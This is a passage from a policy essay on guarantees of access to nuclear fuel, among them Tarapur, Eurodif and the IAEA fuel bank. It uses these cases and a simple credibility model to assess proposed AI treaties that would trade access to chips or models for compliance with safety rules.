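In July 1982 President Ronald Reagan and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi agreed to settle the dispute by having France replace the United States as supplier, leaving the rest of the 1963 agreement intact. Rao explained India's reasoning that October in the Rajya Sabha's *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant* (1982). India wanted the fuel on unchanged terms, and it preferred to try every way of saving the agreement before considering ending it on its own. France accepted that India could reprocess the fuel but then asked for safeguards that would continue after 1993, which India refused to accept as a condition. A member of the Rajya Sabha said the Tarapur plant was running at 40 to 50 per cent of capacity and cited a statement by Gandhi that the remaining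 fuel would last until 1984.

France delivered fuel to Tarapur from 1983 until the agreement expired. India continued to accept inspection at Tarapur after that, but never accepted the full inspection that Congress had demanded. The cut-off failed to win that concession mainly because France did not yet require its customers to accept full inspection.

That option narrowed in 1992, when the main suppliers adopted the same condition. Frontline, an Indian magazine, describes India's search for fuel after that. China, which had not joined the suppliers' group, reportedly sold India 30 tonnes in the mid-1990s, and Indian engineers replaced part of the enriched uranium with fuel containing plutonium. Russia sent 50 tonnes under an agreement of 2000. The Arms Control Association reported that the US State Department called this a violation of Russia's commitments, and Russia could not at first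 repeat the sale. In 2006 Russia agreed to supply more under an exception for reactor safety. Rediff's *Russian fuel for Tarapur within NSG guidelines* (2006) reports that India defended the purchase as urgently needed to keep the station from shutting down, and said it had asked the United States first.

India signed a long-term contract only in 2009, after the suppliers had exempted it from their rule. By then the two reactors had run at half power for many months, according to World Nuclear News' *Russia signs fuel supply contract with India* (2009). Tarapur never closed for lack of fuel, so India had time to find other sources, though it lost electricity and needed a great deal of diplomacy.

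### Eurodif

Iran tried to secure its fuel by buying into the plant that would make it. In 1974 the Shah lent France's atomic energy commission $1 billion to build the Eurodif enrichment plant, and in return Iran could buy 10% of the enriched uranium. Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment. It held its share through a 40% stake in Sofidif, a company that owned 25% of Eurodif.

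Eurodif started work in 1979, the year of the Iranian revolution. The new government had little interest in nuclear power, and it cancelled the agreement and stopped paying. French firms claimed compensation for this and other cancelled contracts, and they tried to freeze the money France owed Iran on the loan. *Republic of Iran and Others v. Sociétés Eurodif and Sofidif* (2021), which reports the litigation, describes Iran as having repudiated the agreements.

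Iran later changed its mind about nuclear power. In 1991, when France and Iran were about to settle, Iran's foreign minister asked for enriched uranium. French newspapers cited in the Los Angeles Times article *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt* reported that the talks broke off because Iran had no working nuclear power station and so no obvious civilian use for the uranium. Under the eventual settlement, Iran kept its shares, but the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs has confirmed that it got no access to the technology and no right to take enriched uranium. Iran also complains, in a statement that the IAEA circulated, that France is illegally holding 50 tonnes of Iranian uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process.

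Eurodif is a weaker example than Tarapur of a supplier breaking its word, because France could say that Iran had pulled out. Iran's stronger argument is that its one-tenth stake in the plant still entitled it to dividends afterwards, but it could not collect uranium because the plant was in France and the French government would not let the uranium out.

### The fuel clauses of the US-India agreement

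India wanted much fuller promises the next time it negotiated with Washington over nuclear fuel. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, a US law of December 2006 let the president waive several requirements for an agreement with India, and the two governments announced a final text in July 2007. The agreement entered into force in December 2008. In 2026, India would seek assured access to AI.

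Its fuel clauses were meant to protect India against a cut-off in several ways. The United States agreed to help India buy fuel on the world market from firms in several countries. It would also support India in building a strategic reserve to cover interruptions over the whole life of the reactors, a reserve that the 1963 agreement had in effect ruled out. If supplies still failed, the two governments would jointly convene a group of friendly supplier countries, such as Russia, France and the United Kingdom, to restore them. As a last resort, India could take "corrective measures" to keep its reactors running. In exchange, India would put its civilian plants under permanent IAEA safeguards.

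No document defines the corrective measures, including India's 2008 safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which repeats the phrase in its preamble. Critics feared that India would one day withdraw reactors from inspection, while American officials insisted that the safeguards were permanent. The vagueness suited both governments because it let India keep something like the threat it had made over Tarapur's used fuel, and the United States did not have to agree that the threat was legitimate.

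The American side also disagreed about how far the promises bound it. When President George W. Bush sent the agreement to Congress in September 2008, he described the fuel assurances as "political commitments" that the text did not make legally binding. The State Department had told a House committee that the assurances covered events such as a trade war or a market failure, and would not protect India from the consequences of another nuclear test. Congress then wrote the administration's interpretation of the assurances into the law approving the agreement. When Bush signed that law, he said it did not change the commitments to India. Congress and Bush could both be accurate, since a law can record that a promise is unenforceable without changing the promise.

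The wording gives some support to the narrow reading. The United States is to "support" a fuel reserve, whose size is not stated, and "convene" suppliers who have made no commitments. Under a general clause, each country carries out the agreement in accordance with its own laws and licensing rules. India had argued for years that the 1963 fuel promise had no such condition, so on this point the new agreement is weaker than the old one. Chellaney (2010), in *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement*, objects that Washington kept the right to suspend or end supply unilaterally, as it had done at Tarapur.

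Nobody has tested the clauses, because no supplier has cut India off since. India has bought uranium from Russia, Kazakhstan, Canada and others, and having several sellers probably protects it better than the promise to call a meeting.

### The fuel bank and the Angarsk reserve

A country without India's bargaining power could hardly negotiate such terms for itself. Governments and other organisations made thirteen proposals for assuring fuel supply after a 2005 IAEA report on the subject, according to a count that the National Academies reproduced. Two of them became reserves that the IAEA can call on: its own fuel bank at Oskemen in Kazakhstan and a Russian stockpile at Angarsk in Siberia.

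| | IAEA fuel bank, Kazakhstan | Russian reserve, Angarsk |
|---|---|---|
| In place since | 2019 | 2010 |
| Size | 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium | 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium |
| Cost | $150 million, for setting up and at least 20 years of operation | About $250 million for the uranium at the time of the 2010 agreement, plus upkeep |
| Funders | The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the US, the EU, the UAE, Kuwait, Norway and Kazakhstan | Russia |
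| Who is eligible | IAEA members that have safeguards on all their nuclear material and comply with them | IAEA members without nuclear weapons that have safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities |
| What triggers a release | A disruption in exceptional circumstances, with no other way to buy fuel | A disruption unrelated to the buyer's non-proliferation record or to unpaid bills |
| Who decides | The IAEA's Director General | The IAEA's Director General, who then contracts with Russia |
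| Price to the buyer | Market price | Market price |

The bank in Kazakhstan began when NTI, an American non-profit organisation, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett on condition that governments add $100 million. The IAEA owns the uranium and estimates that it could make enough fuel to power a large city for three years. A country that needs it applies to the Director General, who checks the request against criteria the agency's Board approved in advance. The Board therefore does not vote on each case, which makes it harder for a powerful member to block a release. The buyer pays beforehand so the agency can restock.

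Russia paid for the Angarsk reserve and maintains it. The IAEA's *International Uranium Enrichment Centre* describes it as a source for members that cannot buy on the open market for political reasons. Once the Director General approves a request, Russia is to supply the uranium through the agency. This arrangement would be of little use to a country in a dispute with Russia, one of the world's largest enrichers. Even the Kazakh bank depends somewhat on neighbouring countries, since the usual routes out of Kazakhstan cross Russia or China.

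Neither reserve appears ever to have supplied a reactor. When the Angarsk stockpile was complete, World Nuclear News reported in *Russian nuclear fuel reserve in place* that Steve Kidd of the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, found it hard to imagine a country needing such a reserve. The reserves may have gone unused because the market works, or because their existence deters cut-offs by making them pointless, but the record does not show which.

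A release from either reserve would solve only part of a buyer's problem. Both hold uranium hexafluoride, which a factory must still turn into fuel assemblies made for a particular reactor. A hostile government could block that step or withhold spare parts. Tarapur needed American parts as well as American fuel in 1980. Uranium keeps for decades, but the models held by an AI counterpart of the bank would become outdated within months.

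### Why many buyers distrusted the reserves

Many countries that imported their fuel were unenthusiastic about guarantee schemes supposedly designed for them. They suspected that the real purpose was to stop them from ever enriching uranium, which they believed Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave them the right to do. Bush had given them reason to suspect this in a 2004 speech, when he proposed that suppliers guarantee fuel to countries that renounced enrichment and reprocessing, and deny the technology to any country that did not already have a working plant. NTI's original offer was likewise meant for countries that had chosen to rely on foreign fuel and had no enrichment of their own. A country that accepted such terms would depend permanently on a few suppliers, who would give up nothing comparable.

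The distrust showed in the votes of the IAEA's Board. The Board approved the Angarsk reserve in November 2009 by 23 votes to 8, with Egypt and Malaysia among the opponents. A year later it approved the Kazakh bank by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions.

The sponsors responded by dropping the condition. The IAEA Bulletin states that the bank does not affect any member's right to develop its own fuel cycle. NTI says the same of Angarsk and adds that users need not accept the Additional Protocol's tougher inspections. The sponsors also presented both reserves as a last resort that would not interfere with the commercial market.

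This met the objection about rights but weakened the bargain. A country can now have access to the reserve and still build an enrichment plant, so suppliers get no new restraint in return. They can only hope that a government with dependable fuel will find enrichment too expensive. That is plausible for a country with a small nuclear programme, where its own enrichment plant would rarely make commercial sense, but dependable fuel will not dissuade a government that wants enrichment for military or prestige reasons.

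Suppliers are most likely to cut off a country whose nuclear intentions they doubt, and such a country may well be ineligible for fuel from the reserves. India could not have used either reserve to replace the American fuel for Tarapur, because it had never accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities. Iran had accepted them by 1979 but had no working power reactor, and by the time it had one, its safeguards record was in dispute.

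## When a promise of access is worth accepting

A fuel reserve reduces the harm from a cut-off, and a firm promise from the supplier makes a cut-off less likely. A recipient has to decide how much of each it needs before it gives up its own programme. A simple model helps with that decision, and a matching calculation for the supplier shows when it is likely to keep its promise. The numbers below are illustrative and do not describe any real agreement.

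### The recipient's calculation

Suppose that access brings the recipient a benefit of *g* a year, after subtracting the burden of the safeguards. Each year the supplier cuts off access with probability *h*, which does the recipient one-time damage of *L*. The recipient could instead go alone, by developing the technology itself or doing without it. Going alone has a present value of *F* at the time the recipient starts, whenever that is. The discount rate *r* measures how much less the recipient values a benefit for each year it has to wait.

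Let *V* be the present value of accepting the guarantee, and count each year's gains and losses at the end of the year. By then the recipient has received *g*. Either the guarantee continues and is worth *V* again, or the supplier has cut the recipient off, in which case it has lost *L* and goes alone. So

(1 + *r*)*V* = *g* + (1 − *h*)*V* + *h*(*F* − *L*),

which gives

*V* = (*g* + *h*(*F* − *L*)) / (*r* + *h*).

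The recipient should accept if *V* is at least *F*. Multiplying both sides by *r* + *h* and cancelling *hF* leaves

*hL* ≤ *g* − *rF*.

The left side is the expected yearly damage from a cut-off. The right side is the yearly advantage of access, which is the benefit *g* minus what the recipient loses by delaying its own programme another year.

If *g* = 10, *r* = 5% and *F* = 80, the recipient loses 4 a year by putting off its own programme, so the net advantage of access is 6 a year. It can then tolerate a 30% chance each year of a cut-off that would do damage of 20, but only a 12% chance of one that would do damage of 50. The table gives the highest yearly risk worth accepting for these and other values.

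| Value of going alone (*F*) | Yearly advantage of access | If *L* = 20 | If *L* = 50 | If *L* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 80 | 6 | 30% | 12% | 6% |
| 160 | 2 | 10% | 4% | 2% |

A country with no alternative will rationally accept quite a shaky promise of access, while a country with good prospects of its own will want a very firm promise. A supplier can therefore win acceptance either by improving its guarantee or by making the alternative worse. Bush's 2004 proposal would have done both, by guaranteeing nuclear fuel and denying enrichment technology.

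Halving the damage from a cut-off does as much to make a guarantee acceptable as halving the likelihood of one, because damage and likelihood affect acceptability only through their product, *hL*. Stockpiles, escrow and similar arrangements reduce the damage, so they help even if the supplier is no more trustworthy than before. Once a guarantee is acceptable, halving the likelihood adds somewhat more value, because access also lasts longer. Starting from a 12% likelihood and damage of 50, where the recipient is indifferent, halving the damage raises the value of the guarantee from 80 to about 98, while halving the likelihood raises it to about 107.

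### The supplier's calculation

The recipient cannot look up *h*, so it has to ask when the supplier would want to break the promise. Breaking it brings some immediate gain, perhaps leverage in a trade dispute or approval from voters. The supplier then loses *s* every year, because it has lost a customer, the recipient no longer keeps the safeguards, and other countries bargain harder. A yearly loss of *s* that never ends has a present value of *s*/*r*, so the supplier keeps its promise as long as the immediate gain from breaking it is at most *s*/*r*. Schelling (1956) described much the same condition in *An Essay on Bargaining*, where he wrote that many agreements hold only because cheating would destroy future deals worth more than the momentary gain.

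With *s* = 2 and a discount rate of 5%, the supplier keeps its promise unless breaking it is worth more than 40. At a discount rate of 50%, that threshold falls to 4. A politician may act as if the rate were 50%, even though no treasury uses one that high. A leader who discounts at 5%, expects a 30% chance of leaving office each year and does not care what happens afterwards has an effective rate of exactly 50%. Short political horizons can weaken a guarantee this much even when the country as a whole would gain from keeping it.

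The two calculations fit together because *h* is the yearly chance that a temptation above the supplier's limit arises. Suppose that temptations worth more than 40 arise once in fifty years and those worth more than 4 arise once in three. The patient supplier then has a 2% chance of breaking its promise each year, and the impatient one has a 33% chance. In the example with damage of 20, the recipient should accept the patient supplier's guarantee and refuse the impatient one's, even if the texts are identical.

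### Commitment and hostages

A supplier that wants a recipient to believe its promise can arrange to lose something by breaking it. Schelling's example is a corporation's legal "right" to be sued. A company that could not be sued would have trouble borrowing money or signing contracts, because the other side could not enforce its promises. Governments often cannot enforce one another's promises either. India, for instance, had no court that could order the fuel delivered to Tarapur. Schelling notes that states once exchanged hostages to make their promises believable.

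Economists have since applied the idea to ordinary commerce. In *Credible Commitments*, Williamson (1983) distinguishes credible commitments, which support an exchange, from credible threats, which belong to conflict and rivalry. Both usually depend on investments that are hard to reverse. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, Williamson (1985) models a manufacturer that can use either general-purpose equipment or specialised equipment, which is cheaper to run but loses part of its value if the buyer cancels. A buyer who can cancel for free must either pay a higher price to cover that risk or settle for the less efficient general-purpose equipment. If the buyer instead posts a hostage equal to the investment at risk, and the manufacturer can keep its full value after a cancellation, the two trade as efficiently as a single firm would, and the price falls, which gives the buyer a selfish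 reason to offer the hostage.

In an access bargain the roles are reversed, because the supplier may cancel and the recipient has made the specialised investment by building its economy around foreign technology and perhaps closing its own programme. By the same reasoning, a supplier that posts a hostage should get better terms, such as stricter safeguards or a higher price.

A hostage adds directly to what the supplier loses by breaking its promise. If the impatient supplier pledges something it values at 30, it will resist temptations worth up to 34 instead of 4. The discount rate does not affect the extra 30, because the supplier loses it at once. If the recipient can also use the whole 30 as compensation, the damage from a cut-off falls from 50 to 20, and the yearly risk the recipient can tolerate rises from 12% to 30%.

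Williamson gives several reasons why a simple cash bond may fail. The party holding it may provoke a breach or find a technicality to keep the money. It may also exaggerate how much it has invested, and so how much it deserves. Long contracts leave gaps, and the holder can use the bond as leverage when bargaining over them. To reduce the first danger, Williamson suggests offering a hostage the other side is less tempted to keep, as when a king who loves two daughters equally offers the ugly one. A supplier could likewise pledge something valuable to itself but nearly useless to the recipient. This would deter the supplier just as well as cash, but it would not compensate the recipient after a cut-off.

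Specialised investment can also serve partly as a bond. In Williamson's account, a buyer that has spent money on facilities useful only for the seller's product will cancel less often, so the seller can offer it a lower price. A data centre that an AI company builds in the recipient's country might have a similar effect. However, the company would bear most of the loss if access ended, while its government might be the one to order the cut-off. The recipient therefore needs a bond whose loss would hurt whoever can stop the service.

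Schelling also suggests dividing the bargain into small steps. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other does too, both may hold back for fear that the other will cheat. If they alternate small payments, neither risks more than one small payment at a time. A supplier could likewise widen access a little each time the recipient accepts another safeguard. Each side would then have less to gain from cheating at any one step and would build up a record of good faith.

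A known end date can remove the incentive to keep a promise for the sake of future business. At the last step, neither side has any future business to protect, so both expect cheating. That removes the reason to cooperate at the step before, and so on back to the start. Williamson notes that the economist Lester Telser's model of self-enforcing agreements unravels in this way unless the end date is uncertain. Real governments are probably less calculating, but a guarantee that relies on future business should still be renewable well before it expires, whereas one backed by a hostage can have a fixed term.

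### Whether reputation is enough

A supplier that breaks its promise to one country may also find others less willing to trust it. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) uses this to explain why self-interested governments often keep agreements even when they would gain on the issue at hand by breaking them. Governments deal with each other on many subjects over many years, and they judge a prospective partner partly by its record, so a bad reputation makes later agreements harder to get.

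Keohane considers two other restraints and finds them weaker than concern for reputation. Injured governments can retaliate, but retaliation is a burden, and each may prefer to leave it to another. When Keohane wrote, members of the world trade agreement had used its retaliation clause only once, without much effect. A government may also hesitate to set a bad precedent, but a rule-breaker keeps the whole benefit of breaking the rule and shares the harm from the precedent with every other country, whereas it bears the damage to its reputation alone.

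Reputation probably would not restrain a dominant AI supplier much. Other countries may distrust the supplier but have no alternative, in which case *s* is small. The supplier can usually blame some fault in the recipient's conduct, so that onlookers disagree about who broke the agreement. A new government may not feel bound by its predecessor's promise, or may even have won office by attacking the agreement.

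Research on economic networks explains why customers may have no alternative supplier. Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* that networks of finance and information tend to concentrate around a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining the hub that others already use. Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to send each other payment instructions. A group of European and American banks set it up in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a rival system owned by one New York bank. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977, and by 2016 some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries did. The banks wanted efficiency, but the system they built also gave governments a way to put pressure on almost anyone.

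A government with authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or deny others the use of it, which they call the chokepoint effect. Either requires suitable laws and agencies at home. In 2019 they judged that the United States, with its allies, could do both in financial messaging, but that on the internet the United States could only collect information, because it had no legal means of making American companies cut other countries off. The US order of June 2026 suspending foreign access to two of Anthropic's models shows that this limit no longer holds for at least some AI services.

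Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as using a network position to gain a bargaining advantage. A supplier can gain such an advantage without cutting anyone off. In the example, a recipient that would lose 50 from a cut-off should make a concession worth 40 to avoid one. If it does, access continues and no cut-off is recorded. A count of past cut-offs would therefore understate the harm from dependence.

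Farrell and Newman also give the best reply to the doubts about reputation. States stay in a network only while they gain more than they lose, so a government that exploits its hub too often gives others a reason to leave. When Washington moved to exclude the Chinese company ZTE from global supply chains, China appears to have reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips. The greater danger to the United States, in their view, is that its European allies will leave, because they control important hubs or could build credible alternatives. European governments protested when the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018 and reimposed sanctions that also applied to foreign firms. They began exploring ways to finance trade outside the American system, though Farrell and Newman expected little practical effect in the short term.

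The reply is convincing about the direction of the effect, but its size depends heavily on the delay. Suppose the supplier's yearly loss of 2 starts five years later than in the earlier example, because customers need that long to build an alternative. The limit on temptation then falls from 40 to about 31 at a discount rate of 5%, and from 4 to about 0.5 at 50%. The prospect of slowly losing customers can still deter a patient government, but it would barely deter a leader facing an election or a crisis. A recipient that expects such leaders needs something the supplier would lose immediately.

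### Complications

The model assumes that everyone can see a breach. Keohane, citing another scholar, notes that reputation works only when a breach is not secret and others can still retaliate. If a supplier that quietly slows its service has a one-in-four chance of being caught, its expected future loss is a quarter as large, and a patient supplier's limit falls from 40 to 10. For such cases, Schelling advises writing the bargain in terms of something both sides can observe, even if it only stands in for what they care about.

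AI technology also changes too quickly for *g* and *F* to stay constant. If a good open-weight model raised the value of going alone from 80 to 160, the yearly advantage of access would fall from 6 to 2, and a guarantee that was attractive when signed might no longer be worth the safeguards it required. A sudden advance by the supplier would have the opposite effect. Either change could make one side want to renegotiate even though the other had kept every promise.

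A recipient with several suppliers can replace one that cuts it off, which lowers *L*. Farrell and Newman give the oil market as an example of a market too diversified to have a single point of control. But several companies under one government count as one supplier if that government can stop them all at once.

The most serious omission is that dependence tends to grow over time. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) describe the general danger as opportunism after a contract is made. The recipient can walk away before signing, but afterwards it builds its hospitals, offices and armed forces around the supplier's technology. Suppose the yearly risk of a cut-off is 15% and the damage starts at 20 but grows by 4 a year. The expected yearly damage is 3 at first, well below the advantage of 6, and reaches 6 after five years. From then on the recipient would do better alone, if it could leave without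 suffering the damage. If leaving would hurt as much as a cut-off, it has to stay. The risk may also rise with the damage, because the supplier can demand more by threatening a country that has more to lose.

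## Proposed AI treaties that offer access

Several proposed AI treaties would give countries chips, computing power or the use of frontier models if they accept safety rules. The proposals describe the rules in much more detail than the access. Most would also deliberately keep members dependent on their suppliers, so that fear of losing access makes them follow the rules.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, which would reserve large purchases of advanced chips for countries that regulate frontier AI to an international standard. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) combines similar controls with a duty to share AI's benefits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the US-based Machine Intelligence Research Institute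 (MIRI), offers a draft treaty that would halt progress towards AI far more capable than people. A looser idea is to let countries use frontier models under supervision if they help stop dangerous AI from spreading.

| | Secure Chips Agreement | Chips for Peace | MIRI draft | Monitored model access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What members give up | Frontier training without regulation and inspection | Unregulated frontier AI, and free export of it to non-members | Large training runs, some AI research and unmonitored chip clusters | Depends on the deal; perhaps their own frontier programme |
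| What they receive | Permission to buy advanced chips in quantity | Subsidised models, computing power, training or cash | Supervised computing power and safe AI applications | Use of frontier models through a monitored service |
| Who supplies it | Companies in the few countries that make advanced chips | The states that gain most from frontier AI | A coalition led by the US and China | The US and its AI companies, or an international body |
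| Who checks compliance | An International AI Agency | A central body, other members and powerful states | A technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors | The supplier, for use of the models; the rest is unsettled |
| What non-members lose | Large purchases of advanced chips | Chips, and possibly cloud computing and model weights | AI chips, chipmaking equipment and some export markets | Use of the restricted models |

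### Chips in return for regulation

Belfield's scheme starts with domestic rules for training runs above a set amount of computing; 10²⁶ operations had become a common threshold by 2024. A developer would assess the risks before such a run, protect the model weights from theft, open its data centres to auditors and pass safety tests before release. An International AI Agency would set common standards and check that countries enforced them. Exporting countries would refuse large sales of advanced chips to any country the agency had not found compliant, though they could reconsider if that country later complied.

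The exporters would first give each advanced chip an identity number and record its owners in a registry, which could begin with reports from only six companies. Audits and security features built into the chips would follow, and refusals would come last.

A certified country would be allowed to buy chips, but no exporter would have to sell it any, so a country that received none could not claim a breach. Belfield says advanced chips are in short supply, so a certified country might still wait behind richer customers. The agency would also have the task, copied from the IAEA's Statute, of promoting access, possibly through training and help with computing infrastructure.

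Chips for Peace comes closer to an access guarantee. The states that stand to gain most from frontier AI would have to contribute to programmes that spread its benefits, especially to members in the Global South. O'Keefe suggests cash, training, subsidised use of frontier models, help in adapting them, and computing power reserved for running them. Recipients could choose among these and would take the lead in identifying which commitments they would find attractive. O'Keefe does not set the size of the contributions and concedes that researchers are far from knowing what an attractive and fair scheme would look like.

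A central organisation would issue the standards, and each member would write them into its own law. The organisation's experts would inspect members, members would assess one another, and powerful members such as the United States would use their own intelligence and diplomacy. A member that broke the rules could be expelled, and would then lose access to frontier hardware and software.

O'Keefe warns that a recipient might abandon the agreement and keep the chips and weights it had received, so the benefits must be useful to recipients yet "robust to their defection". A hosted service would meet both requirements, but the provider could cut off a loyal member as easily as a disloyal one. O'Keefe suggests formal procedures to keep powerful members from acting alone, but only when they coordinate export controls. Extending those procedures to cut-offs would give recipients a protection that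 the proposal lacks.

### A halt with supervised access

The MIRI draft is far more restrictive. It would prohibit training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of Belfield's threshold for extra scrutiny and about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Members would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence, but people could keep using existing models.

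In a post about countries that stay outside the agreement, MIRI suggests rewarding members by letting them use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial work. Wealthier members would give poorer ones technical assistance and help with costs. Non-members could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them, and members might ban imports of their AI services. If any country moved towards superintelligence, the coalition could escalate from sanctions to cyber operations and then to seizing or disabling hardware.

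The draft's promise of access is vague. Its preamble mentions preserving access to AI's benefits as an aim, and Scher and colleagues write that access to AI infrastructure "could" encourage countries to join. The promise is no firmer than the good-faith clause in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*.

A halt would, however, make a guarantee of access to a particular model more useful, because that model could remain worth having for years if the frontier barely advanced.

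The larger problem for a recipient is that its use of AI would depend on the United States and China. The two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council, and each would have a veto over the technical body that runs the agreement. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve, in writing, every training run in the monitored range, including runs in third countries, so either government could block a member's project even if the member had followed every rule. The technical body would have to approve every transfer of AI chips between members. Its director-general could also tighten the training limits immediately, for thirty days, if waiting would create a security risk.

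### Access to models instead of chips

Many countries care more about using good models than about training them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a Frontier AI Collaborative, an international body that would acquire or develop advanced AI systems and distribute them to people the market serves poorly. The collaborative could pool money from member states and development programmes, work with frontier companies and set fair prices. Companies often restrict access to their models to prevent imitation. These restrictions can rule out socially useful applications, so the collaborative could negotiate deeper access.

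Another version is a deal between governments. The United States might let allies use frontier models withheld from the public, while monitoring how they used them. In exchange, the allies would take steps at home to stop weaponised AI from spreading. To limit the danger, the supplier could offer specialised models, models one to three generations behind its best, or a slower service that filters dangerous answers. Each option makes the offer safer for the supplier but less valuable to the recipient, which may struggle to learn how far behind its version is.

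Monitoring would also show the supplier what a foreign government was working on, an example of what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. A defence ministry might refuse access for this reason even if it trusted the supplier not to withdraw it.

Dennis and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), consider a larger trade, in which a state that is behind in AI might reduce its own investment if it were credibly promised a share of the leader's profits and technology worth more to it than a risky race. They survey options but do not draft a treaty. They leave open whether countries should receive equal shares or shares based on population, and which institutions should distribute them. They recommend starting with low-risk help, such as internet infrastructure, while governments discuss what assurances the leading states and companies could offer.

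The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* combines economic redistribution and technology transfer with measures against the spread of dangerous capabilities. The initiative also ran a workshop on specific mechanisms. One, described in its *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries*, is a public AI infrastructure, inspired by India's digital payments system, that would make datasets and models widely available. This might do a lot of good, but countries would have no reason to accept safeguards in exchange for benefits they could get anyway.

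Markets can weaken a bargain in the same way. Dennis and colleagues note that a sharing scheme may be unnecessary if prices keep falling and developers keep releasing open-weight models. An offer of access can persuade countries to accept limits only if it includes something they cannot easily get elsewhere, such as advanced chips or models that developers withhold.

### Limits of the nuclear analogy

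Most of these proposals borrow from the nuclear treaties. AI has no scarce fissile material for inspectors to count, but proponents argue that they could count advanced chips instead. Belfield cites figures showing that each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and O'Keefe says that Taiwan's TSMC makes 90% of advanced AI chips. Frontier training is also hard to hide. In 2024, Belfield thought that the largest runs of 2030 could use tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of electricity, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce.

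This reply is good on building models but weaker on possessing them. Belfield compares training to uranium enrichment, so chips correspond to centrifuges and trained weights to bomb material. A second bomb requires enriching more uranium, but anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost. Running the copies still takes chips, though far fewer than training did.

Chips also become a less reliable measure every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years 10²² operations would be enough to match a model that takes 10²⁴ today. Under the MIRI draft, a developer could then train such a model without approval. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into better methods, whereas Article IV of the NPT protects peaceful research.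 Belfield assumes progress will continue to require ever more computing power, and accepts that the case for the scheme would be much weaker if it did not.

Peaceful and dangerous uses are also harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and ordinary reactor fuel is enriched much less than bomb material. The same AI model might help to design a vaccine or a pathogen. O'Keefe regards AI's much wider range of harmless uses as the most glaring flaw in the comparison with highly enriched uranium. Because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do, the treaty proposals instead regulate the size of a training run, which inspectors can measure. Such a limit will block some harmless projects and miss some dangerous ones. The MIRI draft allows exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, but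 the director-general would decide what was safe, subject to American and Chinese vetoes. Members would probably argue over these decisions much as NPT members argue over enrichment.

Private ownership of frontier AI models makes access harder for a government to guarantee. In 1963 the United States could promise to sell India enriched uranium, but it does not own today's frontier models, and an export licence allows a company to sell without requiring it to. Dennis and colleagues point out that companies may want to keep their most capable systems to themselves and that duties to shareholders may limit what they can give away. A government would need a contract with the company, or a law, to guarantee supply. O'Keefe thinks Chips for Peace would work best if private companies did most frontier development, because states may find it harder to regulate their own AI projects. Private development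 may therefore help with safeguards, but it does not help guarantee the recipient's access.

The rapid ageing of chips benefits the supplier. Belfield argues that countries cannot usefully stockpile chips as they can uranium, because new generations overtake them within years or even months. A country that broke the rules would soon fall behind. Recipients, however, need a guarantee that covers future generations of chips, and neither Belfield nor O'Keefe specifies which generation a member could claim.

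The nuclear institutions also developed slowly. The IAEA had existed for about thirteen years before its members agreed on the model for full inspections. At that pace, an AI agency founded in 2027 would reach the same point in 2040.

Critics of an "IAEA for AI" also argue that governments do not agree about the danger of AI, whereas the main nuclear suppliers broadly agreed about theirs. Belfield replied in 2024 that the leading states already agreed to a remarkable degree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing new models would provide the missing evidence. A year later, Scher and colleagues acknowledged that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to accept a halt. Governments can evidently agree that a risk exists without being willing to give up much because of it.

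### The objection from development and sovereignty

The main objection for countries with little AI industry is that conditional access could make their current dependence on foreign suppliers permanent. Dennis and colleagues describe two ways this might happen. A leading state could restrict trade in a technology that would otherwise spread through the market, then offer to ease the restriction in return for concessions. Or it could offer generous terms, wait until the recipient's economy and public services relied on its models, and then threaten to withdraw the models.

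Contract terms can have a similar effect without any threat. Many technology transfers under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had intellectual-property clauses that made it hard for recipients to adapt green technology to local conditions. A ban on developing competing models could have the same effect in AI.

*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) considers such schemes in light of existing imbalances of power, and argues that rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences how AI's benefits spread. T20 Brasil, a network of think tanks that advised the G20 during Brazil's presidency, objects that a few actors make the decisions about computing power even though job losses and harmful uses cross borders. It wants the G20 to agree on fair terms for governing computing power.

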